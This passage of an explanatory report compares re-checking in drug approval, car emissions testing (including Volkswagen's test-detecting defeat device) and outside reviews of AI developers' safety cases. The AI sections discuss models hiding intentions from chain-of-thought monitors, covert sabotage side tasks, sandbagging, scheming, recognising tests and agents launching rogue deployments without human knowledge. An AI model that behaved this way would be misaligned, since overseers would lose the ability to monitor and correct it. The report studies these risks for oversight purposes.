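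The Duke researchers started with laboratory-grown cancer cells whose response to various drugs was already known. For each drug, they selected the most sensitive and the most resistant types of cell, and measured which genes were more active in one group than in the other. A program then learned how to combine the activity of those genes into a score. In simplified form, a tumour's score and its predicted chance of responding to the drug are

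$$s = \sum_g w_g x_g, \qquad P(\text{sensitive}) = \Phi(a + b s)$$

where $x_g$ is the activity of gene $g$, the weights $w_g$ and the constants $a$ and $b$ come from the data, and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability. A doctor could measure the genes in a patient's tumour, calculate $P$ for two drugs and prescribe the one with the higher value.

The cell data were public, but the papers did not describe the processing well enough for anyone to repeat it. Baggerly and Coombes used the raw data and the reported results to infer what the Duke researchers must have done, an approach that *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines* (2009) calls "forensic bioinformatics". If the correct procedure did not yield a published list of genes, the two tried plausible mistakes until one did.

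One mistake shifted the gene names by a single row. Suppose a program selects the genes in rows 101, 205 and 318 of a spreadsheet, but the list of names starts one line lower because of a header. The paper will name the genes in rows 102, 206 and 319. The predictor may still calculate the same scores, but anyone who reads the paper to find out why it works will study the wrong genes. Some published lists also included genes that the software could not have selected, because the measuring chip did not test for them.

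Swapped labels were more dangerous. In some datasets, the researchers had marked sensitive cells as resistant and vice versa. A model trained on swapped labels makes reversed predictions, so it gives a tumour with a 90% chance of responding a prediction of about 10%. A doctor following that prediction would avoid the drug most likely to work. Baggerly and Coombes also found the same samples entered more than once, sometimes with contradictory labels.

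Across five case studies, Baggerly and Coombes found that the most common errors were simple. They warned that clinical trials were already using the results they examined to assign patients to treatments. None of the errors required advanced statistics to understand, but finding them reportedly took well over a thousand hours. Baggerly and Coombes spent much of their time reconstructing the method, whereas an FDA statistician can start on the calculation almost at once because the company has supplied labelled data, a written method and often the code. The time needed to re-derive AI evaluations would also depend heavily on what the developer was required to hand over.

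### How long the trials continued

Baggerly and Coombes first published their criticism in November 2007. In October 2009, after the longer paper appeared, Duke suspended the three trials that used the predictors and asked outside experts to review the work. The experts did not receive a further critique that Baggerly had sent to the university. They supported the predictors, and Duke restarted the trials in early 2010.

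Duke again stopped enrolling patients in July 2010, after a newsletter reported that one of the lead researchers had made false claims on his CV. Duke closed the trials for good that November, three years after the first published criticism. In 2015 a US government office found that the same researcher had falsified research data. Re-derivation had shown that the results were wrong, but it could not establish whether the errors were deliberate.

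Baggerly and Coombes could publish their technical work but could not stop a trial, which contributed more to the delay than any weakness in the work. A company has to answer the FDA's statistician because the agency can refuse to approve its drug. A review is also less useful if the organisation under review chooses which criticisms the reviewers read.

The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, examined the case and published its report on 23 March 2012. It recommended that researchers release the data behind such a test, described well enough for others to use, along with the computer code and the fully specified procedure. It also recommended that the predictor be tested on samples that were not used to build it, preferably by people who did not know the correct answers.

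Developers had to "lock down" every step of a predictor before formal validation, from processing the raw measurements to turning the score into a recommendation, and make no changes afterwards. Otherwise, a researcher can test one version, adjust it after seeing the answers and report the first test as evidence for the adjusted version. The rule also makes re-derivation possible, because the checker needs to know which version produced the result. Britain's requirement to compare the source code with the installed program at Sizewell B served a similar purpose.

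The same rules could apply to the tasks, grader and statistical analysis in an AI evaluation. They would help less with the model itself because a large AI model, unlike the Duke predictors, cannot practically be rebuilt from public data.

### Does routine re-analysis change approvals?

No one appears to have published a count of how often the FDA has changed a decision because its statistician recomputed a company's results. The RECORD re-adjudication helped change the rules for a drug, but it was a special investigation of one disputed trial, not part of the routine review. The Duke case was outside the approval process.

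Records of rejected applications offer only indirect evidence. Of 302 applications for new types of drug, the FDA approved 151 at the first attempt and another 71 after the company resubmitted. The weaknesses in the 151 unsuccessful first attempts included doubts about the dose (24 cases), a choice of outcome that did not reflect a meaningful benefit to patients (20 cases), and results that differed between trials or study sites (17 cases). A re-analysis might have revealed some of these problems, but a careful reader of the company's own report could also have found many of them.

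A smaller review of 22 initially rejected applications, which RAPS summarises, has the same limitation. In eight of them, the FDA and the company had disagreed about the main outcome. Some of the others had data integrity problems, such as improper accounting for missing data. Re-analysis is good at exposing this sort of fault, which the invented example above also contains, but the summary does not distinguish faults that reviewers found by recalculating from those they found by reading.

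Comparing the two agencies is also inconclusive. They reach the same decision on most new medicines, which suggests that the FDA's recalculations seldom decide the outcome alone. But many companies submit the same trials to both agencies, and a company that expects the FDA to recompute its results has a reason to correct them before European regulators see them. If re-analysis works mainly by making companies more careful, it could be valuable even if it almost never overturned an approval. Nobody has measured that effect, and doing so would be hard while every major company expects an FDA review.

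EMA is better placed to find out, because its pilot adds patient-level data to a process that previously lacked them. It could ask assessors to record a provisional opinion based on the company's report, then give them the data and record whether the opinion changed and why. It could also log the staff hours spent on each application. Ten applications would be too few to estimate a rare effect, but routine submission would soon supply more.

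## Repeat testing of car emissions and the Volkswagen case

The FDA cannot easily repeat a drug company's clinical trial, so its statisticians re-analyse the data. A car is easier to test again. The main American emissions test takes about half an hour of driving, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeats it on some of the models that manufacturers have already tested. The repeat tests revealed that Hyundai and Kia had overstated their cars' fuel economy, but they did not expose Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that detected the test.

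### EPA's confirmatory tests

A manufacturer tests its own cars and submits the results to EPA, which has to certify a model before the company can sell it. The test takes place on a dynamometer, a set of rollers under the car's wheels. A driver follows a published schedule of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust. The rollers have to resist the wheels about as much as the air and the road would. Engineers usually write this resistance, called the road load, as

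$$F(v) = A + Bv + Cv^2$$

where $v$ is the car's speed and the manufacturer works out $A$, $B$ and $C$ for each model. If these numbers are too low, the engine has less work to do and the car appears to burn less fuel.

EPA's *Fuel Economy Label Updates* (August 2024) says the agency independently tests about 15% of models each year, using pre-production cars that manufacturers provide. Elsewhere EPA gives a range of 10% to 15%. *Vehicle Certification and Compliance Testing* (December 2025) says only that EPA tests "a portion" of new cars, and adds that it also tests used cars, usually between one and seven years old.

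EPA chooses which cars to retest by test group, a set of cars with similar engines and emission controls. According to the TransportPolicy guide *US: Compliance and Enforcement*, the agency picks 10% of all groups at random and targets another 5%, mostly because they use new technology or because their results came very close to the limit. The manufacturer may watch the test. A car that fails gets a second attempt, and EPA refuses the certificate if it fails again. When manufacturers run the confirmatory tests, the Code of Federal Regulations requires a retest if the fuel economy differs from the original figure by 3% or more, so the rule defines in advance what counts as a disagreement.

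A fault in a single test group has a 90% chance of escaping the random selection in any one year. Faults that a company repeats across its range are easier to find. If twelve groups share one, and EPA selects each group independently, the chance of picking at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.9^{12} \approx 0.72$$

### Hyundai and Kia

In 2012 an EPA audit found that Hyundai and Kia had overstated the fuel economy of many of their cars by one to six miles per gallon. Consumer Watchdog reports that the EPA began investigating after drivers complained. The sister companies blamed "procedural errors" at their shared test centre in South Korea.

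The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air quality regulator, traced the problem to the road load. Its *Hyundai Kia Settlement* explains that the companies had not calculated the road load by the required method, which can distort both emissions and fuel economy results. The Department of Justice's *United States Reaches Settlement with Hyundai And Kia* also alleges that the companies ran a large number of tests and chose favourable results instead of the average. Selection alone would probably not explain an error of 6 mpg. If repeated tests of a 34 mpg car varied with a standard deviation of 2%, the best of ten would beat the average by about 3%, or 1 mpg.

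The companies corrected their figures in November 2012 and set up a scheme to reimburse owners for the extra fuel. In the 2014 settlement, which covered nearly 1.2 million cars, they agreed to pay a $100 million civil penalty and spend about $50 million to prevent further violations. They also gave up greenhouse gas credits worth an estimated $200 million or more.

EPA lists several other corrections. The table gives the largest change in each company's highway figure.

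| Company | How the error came to light | Example | Old figure | New figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kia | EPA audit | Soul 2.0 automatic | 34 mpg | 28 mpg |
| BMW | EPA audit of road loads | Mini Cooper S manual | 38 mpg | 34 mpg |
| Mercedes | EPA audit | C300 4-Matic | 29 mpg | 28 mpg |
| Ford | Ford found it and told EPA | Lincoln MKZ Hybrid | 45 mpg | 37 mpg |
| Volkswagen group, petrol cars | Investigation of its diesels | Bentley Continental GT Convertible | 24 mpg | 23 mpg |

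The BMW audit shows that a checker may have to measure a test's inputs again as well as repeat the test. If EPA had tested a Mini on rollers using BMW's road-load figures, it would have repeated BMW's mistake. Instead, the agency measured the road load on production cars and found that it was higher than BMW had reported. EPA and BMW then both repeated the fuel economy tests. Ford, which reported its own error, had the largest correction in the table. EPA supervised Ford's new tests and ran some independently.

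### Software that passed an exact repeat

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), pollutants that contribute to smog. The Department of Justice says they realised they could not both meet the limits and attract enough customers, and decided to cheat the emissions test with software.

A court document in the case of one engineer, Liang, reproduced by Derechos, describes the method. The software checked whether the car was following one of the standard speed schedules that EPA used on the dynamometer. These schedules were public and the same for every car, so the software could be written to recognize them. During a test, the emission controls worked fully. In normal driving, the software made them less effective. US law prohibits this kind of software, known as a defeat device.

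In 2013 tests at CARB's certification laboratory, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 0.022 grams of NOx per kilometre on the standard cycle, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 0.016. Both were at least 50% below the limit of about 0.043. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, took this as further confirmation that the cars were working as intended. The repeat test did not expose the cheating, and it helped to rule out a fault as the explanation for the high emissions the researchers measured on the road.

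Switching to another published cycle would not have been enough either. The laboratory also ran the US06 cycle, which represents fast driving and hard acceleration. When its particle filter was not cleaning itself, the Passat's emissions were about 97% below the limit. The Jetta's were about 58% above it, which might have prompted questions but gave little idea of the car's emissions in traffic.

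### The road tests in California

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, had paid Thompson and colleagues at West Virginia University about $69,000 to test American diesels on the road. European researchers had found that diesel cars exceeded their NOx limits on the road by an average of four to seven times. American limits were tighter, and ICCT hoped to show European legislators that diesels could meet them, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*.

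The researchers tested three cars. The original report did not name them, but Carder and colleagues later identified them as a Jetta, a Passat and a BMW. The Jetta and the Passat had the same 2.0-litre engine but different NOx controls. The Jetta's trap stored NOx and periodically broke it down, while the Passat injected a urea solution into the exhaust. The BMW had a 3.0-litre engine and also used urea. The researchers checked all three cars for fault codes, put portable measuring equipment on board and compared its readings with those from the Californian laboratory's instruments.

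They drove up to five routes in each car, with the engine already warm. The ratios below are the average emissions on each route divided by the limit.

| Route | Typical average speed | Jetta | Passat | BMW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway between Ontario and Los Angeles | 78 km/h | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Central Los Angeles | 24 km/h | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Foothills, with about 1,000 m of climbing | 52 km/h | 35 | 16 | 9.5 |
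| Central San Diego | 27 km/h | 34 | 16 | Not tested |
| Central San Francisco | 25 km/h | Not tested | 19 | 1.2 |

Thompson and colleagues report that the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The Los Angeles route closely follows the streets on which engineers had based the laboratory cycle, yet the Passat emitted 19 times the limit there and less than half the limit on the laboratory rollers.

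Some of the difference had innocent causes. The cars carried heavy equipment, the hills made the engines work harder, and the Jetta emitted more NOx while its particle filter was cleaning itself. But the same kinds of driving affected the BMW's emissions much less, except in the hills. The Passat sometimes met the limit on the road, when it cruised at about 120 km/h on flat stretches of a 4,000 km trip to Seattle and back.

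The researchers suggested that the Passat might have a different control strategy from the BMW, a different or undersized catalyst, or a setting that saved urea so drivers could refill the tank less often. They did not accuse Volkswagen, and they warned against generalising from three cars. Their measurements had shown that the laboratory result did not hold on the road, but finding out why required an explanation from the company or access to its software.

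### From the report to the notice of violation

The researchers presented their data at a workshop in March 2014 and submitted the final report to ICCT on 15 May. EPA and CARB wanted to know why the cars emitted so much. Volkswagen at first denied using a defeat device, and in December it gave notice of a voluntary recall.

DieselNet, drawing on the criminal case, reports that Volkswagen told regulators a software update would improve durability and emissions. The update's real purpose was to make the cars switch off their emission controls sooner when nobody was testing them. If a regulator had accepted the company's account and repeated the standard test, the cars would have passed again.

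On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen admitted to CARB and EPA staff that the cars had defeat devices. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the admission came after both agencies demanded an explanation, and that Volkswagen disclosed a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests. EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September, 16 months after the researchers had finished their report. The notice covered 2.0-litre diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, roughly 499,000 cars according to the Congressional Research Service. In it, EPA alleged emissions of up to 40 times the standard.

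Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice, and accepted a $2.8 billion criminal penalty (Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*).

### What a repeat test can establish

Let $E(c)$ be a car's true emissions under driving conditions $c$, and let $c_0$ be the conditions of the official test. The manufacturer reports a measurement of $E(c_0)$. If EPA repeats the test exactly, it measures $E(c_0)$ again, so it can detect a badly set dynamometer, a favourable selection of results or an invented number. Hyundai and Kia's reported figures were wrong even for the official test, so a properly conducted repeat could expose the errors.

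Volkswagen's reported figures could be accurate, but the public breathes the emissions from ordinary driving, so the official result is useful only if $E(c_0)$ is a reasonable guide to $E(c)$ on real roads. Exact repeats of a test can check the measurement, but no number of them can show whether the result holds outside the test. That requires varying the conditions, whether the subject is a car or an AI model that recognises tests.

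### Unfamiliar cycles and road tests

A week after the notice, EPA told manufacturers that it might add other driving cycles and conditions to its confirmatory tests to look for defeat devices. The letter, Bunker (2015), *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, did not specify the cycles, so a company could not program a car in advance to detect them. EPA warned that the extra testing might lengthen the process. It cited existing regulations as its authority, so it could have run such tests before the scandal. CARB also announced enhanced tests for diesel cars.

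On 2 November, CARB (2015) told Volkswagen that the new "non-traditional" screening cycles had exposed the same kind of behaviour in a 2016 Audi A6 and a 2014 Volkswagen Touareg, both larger diesels that the original notice did not cover. The Touareg had also failed a standard certification test. EPA issued a second notice that day, less than six weeks after its letter to manufacturers. CARB reported that Volkswagen and Audi officials then conceded that the problem extended to all their 3.0-litre diesels from model years 2009 to 2016.

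This is good evidence that unfamiliar test cycles can reveal a defeat device, although the regulators already had reason to suspect this manufacturer. Deterrence is much harder to measure, because a company that decides not to cheat leaves no defeat device for regulators to find.

Road tests vary the conditions more, but they are less precise. On the highway route, the Jetta emitted 0.41 grams of NOx per kilometre on one run and 0.81 on another, which included rush-hour traffic and a filter cleaning. Its average highway fuel economy was 45.3 mpg, with a standard deviation of 8.6. Emissions of 15 times the limit stand out despite that much variation. The software in the Volkswagen group's petrol cars sometimes made them change gear more economically during the test. This altered the fuel economy figures by only about 1 mpg, which would almost certainly have been too little to detect in a few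 road trips.

An unfamiliar cycle on a dynamometer is a useful compromise because the laboratory can still control temperature, load and speed. Before the scandal, a European Commission working group was considering randomly generated laboratory cycles and road tests. ICCT (2014) describes the group's task as adding real driving to the approval process for new cars. In the United States, Carder and colleagues proposed "surprise" or periodically refreshed cycles, a wider range of temperatures and altitudes, and road measurements like those already required for heavy vehicles. EPA's December 2025 description of its testing still mentions only standard cycles on a dynamometer.

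## Outside reviews of AI developers' safety arguments

The outsiders who have reviewed AI developers' safety arguments so far saw what the companies agreed to show them. EPA can test a car under conditions it chooses because the manufacturer needs its certificate, but these reviewers had no such power. METR did most of the reviews, and a team of six safety and AI specialists did another. The reviewers found gaps in reasoning, a doubtful answer about training and a miscounted survey response. None of the reviews lists recomputing the developer's test results among its methods.

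Some outside reviews were narrow by design. In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI retrained it for harmful tasks to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it, and METR (2025) reviewed the method and the results. A recommendation was in scope only if OpenAI could carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. Rebuilding the evaluation software would probably have taken longer than that. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI's model card lists which outside recommendations the company adopted and which it did not.

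### Questions that changed a report

In its pilot sabotage risk report of summer 2025, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR reviewed the report from 20 August to 28 October (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the report, an internal critique and sample data from its alignment assessments, which look for signs that a model has harmful aims.

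METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of statements that had to be true for METR's analysis to hold. To test the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic allowed this, but METR had conducted only one interview by the time it published. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

The checklist exposed one doubtful answer. Anthropic's argument relied partly on Opus 4 being unable to hide its reasoning during complex tasks. Opus 4 writes out a chain of thought, which monitors can read, before it acts. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out and still act on them. Anthropic first told METR that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic carried out its own further investigation, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and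 revised parts of its report.

METR could not directly verify Anthropic's figures for effective compute, an estimate of how much computation a model would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. Anthropic used these figures to help rule out a dramatic jump in capability between an earlier model and Opus 4. It redacted them from the public report but showed them to METR and explained some of the method. They were among the few redactions that METR considered material to its assessment, so the public had to rely on METR, which was itself relying on Anthropic's figures.

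An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with many of the others. METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might have learned to pursue bad aims almost by instinct, without writing any reasoning that a monitor could catch.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applied a similar process to Claude Opus 4.6 in February and March 2026. METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points. In reply, Anthropic disclosed methodological problems in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The model's true performance was probably lower than reported, which made it look somewhat less dangerous, but the disclosure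 also made METR slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed faults in the report's other experiments. Re-deriving a few of those experiments would have been a direct way to check for such faults.

Another answer concerned an automated scan of Anthropic's training tasks for any that rewarded the model for seeking power. The scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic had people review those tasks, which removed much of METR's doubt. Readers of the report could not have known about the 4%, which METR learned of only through private correspondence.

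METR again agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. It objected that Opus 4.6 might recognise Anthropic's artificial scenarios as tests, and that Anthropic had offered little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do alone. Anthropic revised its report during the review, which let METR drop two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and recommends the review of the original, so that readers can see what Anthropic first submitted.

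### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. From this it inferred that the model was not close to automating research in any key field, and that the risk of a catastrophe by that route was very low. Its main evidence for the upper limit on the model's abilities was a survey of 16 of its staff, which it relied on because the model was too capable for most of the automated tests. The survey was also central to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which METR began on 6 March and published on 8 May.

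Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, details of its later conversations with participants, an internal review of the report, and some results from its monitoring of whether AI research is speeding up. METR does not mention receiving the individual answers.

The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an "L4", Anthropic's grade for an entry-level researcher, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools and supporting software. Eleven of the 16 people chose the lowest probability offered, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Three said that such a replacement was likely, and two said that it was already possible.

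Anthropic contacted those five and said they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But it told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and had treated the missing answer as a no.

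| Stage | Below 50% | Likely | Already possible | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 11 | 3 | 2 | – |
| After follow-up, as Anthropic reported it | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After follow-up, corrected | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

METR (2026) classified the miscount as a significant issue in its original review. It expected Anthropic to correct the statement, so it also published an updated review without that issue. The updated review also omits a minor complaint that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements to the model's tools and supporting software.

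### Why the miscount mattered less than the question

Suppose that the 16 participants were a random sample of employees who knew the model well, and that a share $s$ of all such employees believed it met the threshold. The chance that none of $n$ participants would say so is $(1-s)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on $s$:

$$s = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The limit is about 17% for 16 answers and about 18% for 15, so leaving out the missing answer hardly changes it. If the sixteenth person had said yes, Anthropic could not have written "none", but a large majority would still have disagreed.

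The answer options were a much bigger problem. Fifteen people who each saw a 1% chance that the model could soon replace a researcher would have produced the same result as fifteen who each saw a 45% chance, which is hard to reconcile with a very low risk. Neither surveying more people with the same options nor recounting the answers perfectly would have helped. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting participants give any percentage.

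The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, a safety level at which Anthropic would need stronger safeguards, and its opening told participants that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached that level. A label on the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic then followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign that these conversations put strong pressure on anyone, but it read only summaries of them.

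METR also doubted how much the employees could know. Its earlier controlled trial of AI's effect on programmers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can judge such effects accurately. It was especially sceptical of their estimates of what a new model might do with better tools.

Even an accurate survey would have left a gap in the argument. Progress could speed up dangerously without full automation if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the research direction. Anthropic also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research. METR thought this likely but wanted an explicit argument for it.

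METR judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to show that the risk was very low. It still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, mainly its own evaluations and the months of public use without credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence.

This was a reasonable judgement in May, but evidence from months of public use cannot justify a model's initial release. A regulator deciding before release would have had only the survey, Anthropic's other internal evidence and whatever tests outsiders could finish in time.

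### Narrow and broad claims about scheming

Google DeepMind published its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so outsiders could examine it without special access. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), describes a review by six people. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. METR gives dates for its own reviews but no staff hours, so it is hard to compare the effort behind them. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the six reviewers began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

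The case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and the circumstances in which it is running, to cause severe harm. DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities. If both are necessary, lacking either one is enough to keep the model from causing severe harm by scheming.

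Barrett and colleagues doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither failure depended on concealment. These examples count against the claim in DeepMind's diagram that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned. They count less against the text of the case, which is mostly about harm through scheming, because neither incident involved sabotage.

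The reviewers then asked how much the test results supported DeepMind's claims. They compared how likely the results would be if a claim were true with how likely they would be if it were false, which we can write as a ratio:

$$R = \frac{P(\text{results} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{results} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

The larger $R$ is, the more the results support the claim. Barrett and colleagues found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support for the broad claim that the model lacks the stealth that would matter in actual use. They reached the same two verdicts for situational awareness.

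The same scores can lead to both verdicts, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model without the ability has a 90% chance of scoring poorly. A model that could reliably do DeepMind's tasks would score poorly only 20% of the time, perhaps because of a bad harness, so $R$ is 4.5 for the narrow claim. But a model capable of dangerous stealth in actual use might fail these tasks 60% of the time, because in actual use it would have different tools or more time to learn how people check it. For the broad claim, $R$ is therefore only 1.5. Someone who started out 50% confident in each claim would become 82% confident in the narrow one and 60% confident in the broad one.

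Barrett and colleagues gave verbal grades instead of numbers because they considered the probabilities too subjective and the tests too dependent on one another. Their listed steps include checking the logic, searching the literature and building counterarguments, but not running DeepMind's evaluations, even though the company had made them public. Re-running the evaluations would have done little to settle the broad claim, because the main dispute was whether the tasks resembled actual use.

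The reviewers also had to fill in missing parts of the case. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own thresholds, including losses above $1 billion and more than 100 deaths. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind also had not proved that the model was not sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

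It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to release the model or had written it mainly as research. Barrett and colleagues judged it by the standards for a release decision. This seems harsh if it was mainly research, but those are the standards that matter to a regulator.

### Testing four companies' models

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents METR's own assessment instead of a review of a company's argument. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about those models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was progressing. METR combined this information with its own tests of the companies' internal models and of public ones.

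METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against efforts to stop it. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

METR tested the internal models itself, so it did not have to accept the developers' own scores. It still needed the companies to describe their internal monitoring and use of AI. The public sees less than METR did, because each company could redact its non-public information. METR reported a redaction explicitly only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

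The companies could not veto the report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier arrangements. But any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information, so we can't tell from the list of four whether another did. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that it needs good relations with the companies and had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

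### More access, less published evidence

The May 2026 review is the latest review of a developer's own risk report in METR's *Featured Research*, a list that runs to late September. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the authority to request an outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, but the blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so.

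METR carried out a larger investigation at Anthropic, which it published on 5 November. Over about 11 weeks from mid-August, it studied internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main estimate that, since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

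According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an earlier estimate of this figure was about 1.7, and including more of Anthropic's internal models raised it to 1.9. An outsider working only from public releases would have lacked those models' scores.

METR also polled and interviewed employees informally. Those using the most capable internal model rated themselves on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This does not contradict the figure for benchmark scores, because personal productivity and benchmark growth are different measures. Still, a reviewer who had only the employees' answers might have formed a very different idea of the company's progress.

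Anthropic let METR publish its conclusions but redacted much of the evidence. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, this limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates. In a response included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

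His argument has some force, since a description of what speeds up AI research is also advice on how to do it. But METR says that the public must rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal, according to a German translation of its text, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (2026). Anthropic could get a second opinion without publication by showing the same data to another group under the same restrictions and letting that group calculate the estimate independently.

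### What a full re-derivation would have needed

All of these exercises included document review, which was often demanding and involved many rounds of questions. The *Frontier Risk Report* added fresh measurements. The three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports also drew on fresh measurements, because METR had already estimated the models' time horizons for other purposes. The November investigation came closest to re-derivation, since METR made its own estimate from Anthropic's scores. But press accounts do not describe METR rescoring the underlying test attempts, so an error in the scores could have carried over into the estimate.

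The materials needed for a re-derivation differ from one result to another.

| Result | What the reviewers had | What a re-derivation would need |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 16 employees | The questions and summaries of the follow-up | Each original answer, the follow-up messages and the rule for counting changed answers |
| Effective compute of Opus 4 | Estimates and some explanation of the method | Training records and the experiments behind the estimated gains from better algorithms |
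| Scan of training tasks | Information about the results and failures | The tasks, the scanning instructions and the verdict on each task |
| SHADE-Arena score | The reported score and a warning about its faults | Recorded attempts, grading rules and a description of the known faults |
| DeepMind's stealth and awareness tests | The published tests and results | The tested version of Gemini, its settings and the recorded attempts |

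The survey would have been the easiest to check. Anthropic could have removed the names and handed over a small table, and a checker would have found the missing answer in minutes. Regrading stored attempts takes longer but doesn't require access to the model. Both would take far less work than the two person-years that Combustion Engineering spent on STRIKIN-II.

Rebuilding an entire evaluation takes more work, because the checker also needs the same version of the model, and its raw chains of thought if the grader uses them. The four companies gave METR this kind of access for the *Frontier Risk Report*, so providing it is feasible, at least for a trusted group. Effective compute would probably be the hardest result to release, because the records would reveal how the company trains its models.

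A checker also needs to be free to report a disagreement. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the Opus 4.6 and automated-research reviews but did not. The only redaction reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR wants future agreements to let a company remove sensitive details but not block a whole review. That protection would matter even more for a re-derivation, because a recalculated score that contradicts the developer's is harder to dismiss as a difference of opinion, and a company might be more tempted to suppress it.

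## Errors in AI evaluation software and how they came to light

The outside reviewers mostly took AI developers' scores as given. Errors in evaluation software have more often been found by people who built or used a test and later rechecked it, sometimes because the results looked odd. They have found faults in tasks, graders, harness settings and statistics, some large enough to change what a score appeared to show about a model.

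### Tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench measures whether a model can repair real software. Each problem comes from a fault that programmers reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the fault report and the unrepaired code, and writes a change. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model can't see, one to check that the fault is gone and one to check that everything else still works. The change has to pass every test in both sets.

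Programmers wrote those tests to check their own repairs, so a different repair that works equally well can fail. To try to fix this, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems in 2024, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500 as a cleaner set called SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then routinely reported scores on this set when they released models.

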